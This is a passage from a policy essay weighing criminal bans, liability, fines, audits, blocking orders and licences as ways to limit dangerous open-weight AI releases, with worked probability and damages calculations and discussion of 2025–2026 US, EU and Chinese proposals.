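Across the full range of the estimate, the cost will take between 17 months and almost four years to fall from $100 million to $10 million. If ten times as many groups can afford the lower price, the number of capable developers will rise from 20 to 200 in that time. A ban with 90 per cent compliance will then go from working well to hardly working, because the number of developers violating it will rise from two to 20.

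People who start from someone else's weights need much less money. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had spent $294,000 turning an existing model into its reasoning model R1. Training the existing model had cost it about $6 million. Both figures are the company's own and leave out staff and earlier experiments.

The cost of using a given capability falls even faster than the cost of training it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The simulated break-ins that Vals ran with DeepSeek's model in 2026 cost $2 to $3 each. Most of these estimates concern general ability, and the cost of a particular dangerous skill might fall more slowly if the training data is hard to get.

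### Models from abroad

A national ban also does not cover developers in other countries. If 5 of the 20 developers are abroad and ignore it, there is still a 23 per cent chance of a release each year, even if the other 15 all comply. NTIA warned that if other countries with capable developers do not also restrict weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. It also warned that investment and skilled people may move to countries with looser rules.

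A government could try to keep foreign models out. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which the Senate referred to its Judiciary Committee. TechInformed reported that the bill would prohibit Americans from downloading models such as R1 and could lead to prison sentences of up to 20 years.

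The relevant section of the bill prohibits "the importation into the United States" of AI technology developed or produced in China, but does not mention downloading. Its definition of technology includes software, so downloading weights from a server in China could well count as importing them. But the bill does not define "importation", although it takes a definition of "export" from existing law. If someone in Ohio downloads R1 from a computer in Virginia, the weights are already in the country, and a court might decide that only the company that first brought them in had imported them. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, published by Senator Hawley's office, also refers to imports and exports rather than downloads in its list of the bill's effects.

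The reported prison terms have a firmer basis. The bill adopts the criminal penalties for breaking export controls, which under the U.S. Code apply only to people who act wilfully and those who aid them. Someone who downloaded R1 without knowing about the ban would probably not have committed a crime, although the bill also includes civil penalties that do not require wilfulness.

A more basic problem with the bill as a way to prevent attacks is that its import ban can keep a hospital in Ohio from using a Chinese model to find flaws in its own network, without stopping an attacker in Moscow from using the same model against the hospital. The ban also depends on where a model comes from, so it would cover a harmless Chinese translation program and miss a dangerous French model. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that such a sweeping measure might damage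 American technology instead of protecting it. Hawley presented the bill as a way to cut economic and technical ties with China, so it is unfair to judge it only as a safety law, but those who want to stop dangerous releases should not copy it.

China's draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure would be better targeted, because it applies to developers. If each of the main countries with capable developers had a similar law, an attacker would have far fewer places to look for a model.

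### Choosing whom to prosecute

If thousands of people break a ban, prosecutors have to choose whom to charge, and they may choose those who are easiest to find. A researcher who publishes under her own name and describes exactly what she did is a much easier target than an anonymous criminal.

DeCSS shows how widely people may break a law of this kind. The studios sued a hacker magazine over the program. USENIX's *OTHER DeCSS ISSUES*, a slide from a talk by the law professor Pamela Samuelson, says that by the court's reasoning others were breaking the law too. It lists a copyright professor whose course website linked to sites with the program, students who shared addresses of such sites, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist whose online gallery included the code as haiku, and anyone who printed the code on a T-shirt.

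American courts seldom stop a prosecution because other offenders were not prosecuted. David Wayte refused to register for the draft and wrote to tell the government. Hundreds of thousands of other young men had not registered either, but officials prosecuted only a few, all of whom had reported themselves or been reported by others. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected his challenge because he had not shown that the government prosecuted him because of his protest.

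A guilty developer should not be let off just because others have escaped prosecution. But a policy like the one in *Wayte* would give developers a reason to publish anonymously and withhold what their tests found, which would make dangerous releases harder to detect. It would also make it easy for officials to punish a critic while ignoring a friendly company that had done the same thing.

Prosecutors could reduce both dangers by publishing their criteria in advance. They might prioritise cases against whoever first makes a capability public, people who hide what a model can do, and those who keep a model online after a warning. A developer charged despite meeting none of the criteria could then ask for an explanation. The criteria would also direct prosecutors' effort towards the releases that add the most danger.

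### What a delay is worth

A ban that eventually fails may still be worth having if people use the delay to protect themselves. Suppose hospitals need two years to repair their systems. With 20 developers and no ban, the chance that nobody publishes the dangerous model in that time is 13 per cent. If the ban deters 90 per cent of the developers, the chance rises to 81 per cent. If 5 of the 20 are abroad and ignore the ban but everyone else obeys, the chance is 60 per cent.

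The benefit would be much smaller for an ability that foreign developers are close to matching. If a Chinese company is certain to publish an equally capable model in six months, an American ban delays the ability's release by at most six months, however well it works at home. With 200 capable developers, 90 per cent compliance still leaves 20 who don't comply, so hospitals have no better chance of two years without an incident than they would with only 20 developers and no ban.

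Mishcon de Reya accepts that keeping weights closed "may buy time" but doubts that it will change the long-term outcome. For patients, the outcome depends largely on whether hospitals use that time to fix their most serious flaws. Once an equally dangerous model is easy to download from abroad, prosecuting someone for publishing another prevents very little, and legislators should remove that capability from the ban.

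## Would other rules prevent the harm at less cost?

Legislators who accept the last-resort principle use criminal law only where milder means would not work as well. Feinberg included a similar condition in his harm principle, under which preventing harm is a good reason for a criminal law only if probably no other means would be as effective without doing more damage to other values.

Taken literally, the condition is easy to satisfy, because two policies are hardly ever equally effective. Suppose a criminal ban would cut the yearly chance of a dangerous release from 64 per cent to 10 per cent, while a licence rule backed by fines would cut it to 12 per cent without sending anyone to prison. The licence rule is slightly less effective, so the ban still meets the condition. Edwards's condition, that there be no morally better way to prevent the harm, is more useful because legislators could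 decide that the extra 2 percentage points do not justify the damage prison does.

One rule can also be milder than another for some people and harsher for others. If 500 developers each spent $200,000 a year on licence applications, the scheme would cost them $100 million a year in total, and most of these developers would never have released anything dangerous. A ban with two prosecutions a year might burden everyone else less, but it would burden the two defendants far more.

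| Instrument | When it acts | Whom it reaches | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | After the harm | Developers with money | Long lawsuits, and useful models that developers withhold | The harm exceeds the developer's assets |
| Regulator's fine | After a breach, often before any harm | Companies with revenue the regulator can reach | Paperwork and inspections | The offender is anonymous or poor |
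| Audit | Before release and regularly afterwards | Large companies | Fees and staff time | The auditor lacks information or independence |
| Blocking order | Just before or during a release | Developers that officials are watching | A mistaken order shuts out lawful users | The weights are already public |
| Staged access | During a release | Users the developer has approved | Other users have to wait | Somebody leaks the weights |
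| Licence | Before a release | Developers above a threshold | Delays to harmless models | The developer is abroad or under the threshold |

### Paying for the damage

Under strict civil liability, a developer must pay for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed extending it to training and deploying advanced AI. Without strict liability, a victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and engineers may not know of any precaution that would have made the model safe.

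The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. It would make companies that have trained a model with more than about 10^26 operations strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including any caused by models that others derived from those weights.

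D would probably have to pay if it was large enough for the bill to cover. D could have foreseen an attack on hospitals if its own tests had revealed the ability. It would not matter that A used U's version. D's lawyers might still dispute whether one hospital chain counts as critical infrastructure. The bill exempts U unless he is also a large developer, but the patients' families could sue him under ordinary law.

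*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also says that secrecy about testing makes it hard to establish who is liable. Strict liability avoids much of this problem. It also means that a developer gains nothing in court by skipping tests, because not knowing about a danger is no defence.

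*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes making whoever runs the model liable instead. This is sensible for a hosted service, because the company that runs the model can also change it. For open weights, A would be liable rather than D, and the families may never find A.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), takes nearly the opposite approach. A developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). If D had been careless but not reckless, publishing the two documents could save it from paying anything.

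### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Suppose D has assets of $5 billion, and its release creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but D can never pay more than $5 billion, so its expected liability is:

1/1,000 × $5 billion = $5 million

If D could remove the danger by spending $20 million on tests, the spending would benefit society but leave D's shareholders worse off. The American economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company can make the problem worse by moving a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's bill guards against this by covering parent companies that manage the work day to day, but it does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

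Weil's suggested remedies are compulsory insurance, which would make a developer pay for the risk in advance, and punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could easily have been disasters. Suppose that for every $100 billion attack there are 100 minor ones, each causing $2 million of damage. To make up for the $95 billion that D could not pay after a disaster, courts would add $950 million to D's bill for each minor attack. There is a 10 per cent chance of a minor attack, so D's expected punitive damages would be $95 million. Added to the $5 million that D could already expect to pay for a disaster, this equals the expected damage from a disaster, $100 million.

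The calculation works in theory, but a judge would have to estimate how many minor attacks occur for each disaster of a kind that has never happened. American courts would also struggle to award such sums. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 475 times the compensation. Some disasters, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, might also happen without any minor incident beforehand.

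Insurance is more practical, although insurers may refuse to cover losses of $100 billion. The American nuclear industry handles this problem with a common fund. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators must contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together, the insurance and contributions provide about $16 billion. A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, but it would not make foreign developers pay, and D would still have less to lose than the families.

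### Fines and audits

A regulator can fine a company before anyone is hurt. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with €20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €600 million. These fines are tiny compared with the damage from a disaster, but the Commission can impose them for missing tests alone.

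The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but that would do little once other people had copied the weights. The fines would probably not affect U either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing safeguards usually takes far less.

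The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely mainly on inspection. Any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessments. It would also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. If it published the weights of a model that it had only hosted before, it could have to publish a new report.

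Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan. An outside auditor would check each year whether they had followed it. The largest companies would need a licensed verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan was good enough. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies would be in this group.

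The Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed in law, because best practice changes as models improve. But the companies would choose and pay their verifiers, who would be immune from most lawsuits after a catastrophe. A verifier that approved inadequate safety measures could lose its licence, which gives it some reason to be strict. The Canary Institute's commentary also points out that the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to demand documents and no money for the new office.

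### Stopping a release

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a court generally could not review it until the Secretary issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew it.

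Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, connected companies and people who knew about the order and acted with them. U could therefore carry on, having never heard from D. Officials could not cite an imminent catastrophic risk to stop a model under other laws. This might prevent a repeat of the June letter to Anthropic, unless officials gave a different reason.

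The bill has not become law. The House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, and on 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

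In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which relies on a Politico report, the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access.

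Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises the draft for letting only one federal court in Washington stop a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. It also objects that AI companies might pay the evaluators. That would create a conflict of interest, but a levy on the whole industry could fund evaluators without letting each company choose its own. Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend, because it would protect developers against orders with no stated reasons, and a judge can issue a temporary order quickly.

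Officials could act on a predicted attack before anyone died, so the 50-death threshold is less alarming than it sounds. The word "imminent" is a greater problem in both bills. If D publishes on Friday and the first attack is likely to come in six months, D could argue that the attack is not imminent, even though Friday is the last day an order could keep the weights private. A better test would be whether the chance to prevent the harm was about to disappear.

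### Licences and a crime of evading them

A licence rule avoids this problem by requiring the developer to get permission before publishing. Officials could also require a staged release, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, and allow publication only after defenders have had time to prepare. Mishcon de Reya also favours different levels of access with accountability. The firm notes that commercial providers often refuse to help with lawful security tests, even when the tester has written permission.

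In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) compares AI regulation with the rules for medicines and cars. Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, once wanted an equivalent of the US drug regulator for software. He now thinks that approach would suit general-purpose AI badly, because the regulator approves a drug for particular uses and nobody can list all the uses of an AI model. Car makers instead certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, while drivers need their own licences. A licensing office could take account of his objection by testing for a few dangerous abilities without restricting other uses.

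The law could then reserve prison for developers who deliberately evade the system. It would be a crime to publish a covered model knowing that it needed a licence and had none, to lie about test results, or to defy an order to stop. Late paperwork would lead to a fine. A developer that honestly reported a frightening result would be safe from prosecution.

This is a smaller role for criminal law than a general ban on dangerous releases, and it is easier to justify as a last resort because a company can defeat fines and audits by hiding its results. But licences would delay harmless models, and officials might refuse too many applications because they would get the blame for an attack and little credit for a useful release. Requiring officials to give reasons would help. Clear standards, a short deadline and a quick appeal would also help, and could make the rule more likely to survive a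 free-speech challenge.

### The case for open release

In 2026 more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Buytaert says the letter followed news that US officials were considering measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open models. The case for open release is strong, even for fairly powerful models.

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings, check its developer's safety claims and repeat an experiment years later. If they use a hosted model, the company can replace it without warning, leaving them unable to reproduce their results. Mishcon de Reya adds that lawyers and investigators need local models for privileged or classified material that they cannot send to an outside provider.

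Open weights also let small companies build products without renting a model from a rival. If only the largest developers can afford the required tests, regulation may protect their profits without making anyone safer. Buytaert also worries that countries and organisations will depend on a few providers whose systems they cannot inspect.

Restrictions may also weaken defenders more than attackers. According to Mishcon de Reya, the defenders in the July attack on Hugging Face had commercial models that limited the cyber abilities they needed, while OpenAI had reduced those limits on the models that carried out the attack. The firm compares this with cryptography, where engineers assume an enemy knows the algorithm and build systems that stay secure anyway. With the same approach, hospitals would prepare for attackers who have the best models instead of relying on a ban to keep those models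 away.

The deepest argument for distributing AI widely is that if a few companies or one government controlled the best systems, nobody else might be able to resist them. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* reports that in August Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote that the safest approach to superintelligence was to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it". Wide distribution would let people check one another. If a model's owners used a delay in publishing it to entrench themselves, keeping it private could be as hard to reverse as publishing it. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models makes the worry more concrete, because a hospital running downloaded weights would not have depended on either the government or the company.

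### The reply

People who want to restrict dangerous releases can accept most of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. MacCarthy calls a ban on open models a terrible idea. He wants open and closed models to face the same safety tests, with a ban only on those that fail. Researchers and small companies could still use the great majority of open models.

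Wide distribution is also a poor defence where one attacker can do enormous harm. Suppose that a million people receive a model that can help make a deadly virus, and that each has an independent 1 in a million chance of using it successfully for that purpose. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The other people's good intentions would not stop the virus from spreading, and their copies of the model might not produce a vaccine in time. Zuckerberg's argument is much stronger for propaganda or political surveillance, where citizens with good tools can expose what a government does.

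MacCarthy responds to the claim that a ban would stop only honest users by arguing that American law can reach many of the hosting sites and cloud companies that people need for large models. He would also make passing the tests a condition of selling in the United States, which would give foreign developers a reason to cooperate.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if clear evidence showed that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July he had seen no public evidence that any open model was dangerous enough to block, though he expected one to be eventually. His standard is right for a permanent ban, but too demanding for a delay of a few weeks while testers look for that evidence. Restrictions still risk concentrating power, which is a good reason to keep the list of forbidden abilities short and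 to give rival companies and independent researchers access to restricted models.

### Choosing a rule for each case

A licence with staged access is the best of these options for the single-release case, because D is easy to identify, has much to lose and controls the weights until publication. Officials could have let hospitals use the model to repair their networks before anyone decided whether to publish the weights. Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims if the tests missed a danger. U is harder to control because he may ignore the licence and have no money for damages. Officials would have to rely on hosting sites to remove his version, and on prosecution if he knowingly supplied criminals.

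Rules for models that could cause a catastrophe are of little use when the harm accumulates from many actors. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident, so thousands of separate frauds would not count as a catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's bill can add up harm over 12 months, but it would take more than 10 million thefts of $100 to pass its $1 billion threshold, and courts might not treat stolen money as damage to property.

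Banks are in a better position to prevent these losses than the developer of an email tool. Since October 2024, British payment companies have usually had to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The sender's and recipient's companies split the cost, which gives the first a reason to question suspicious payments and the second a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. Companies can deduct up to £100 from most claims, because full refunds may make customers less careful. The rule applies whichever AI tool wrote the email, and nobody has to work out which of 500 people posted the copy that the thief used.
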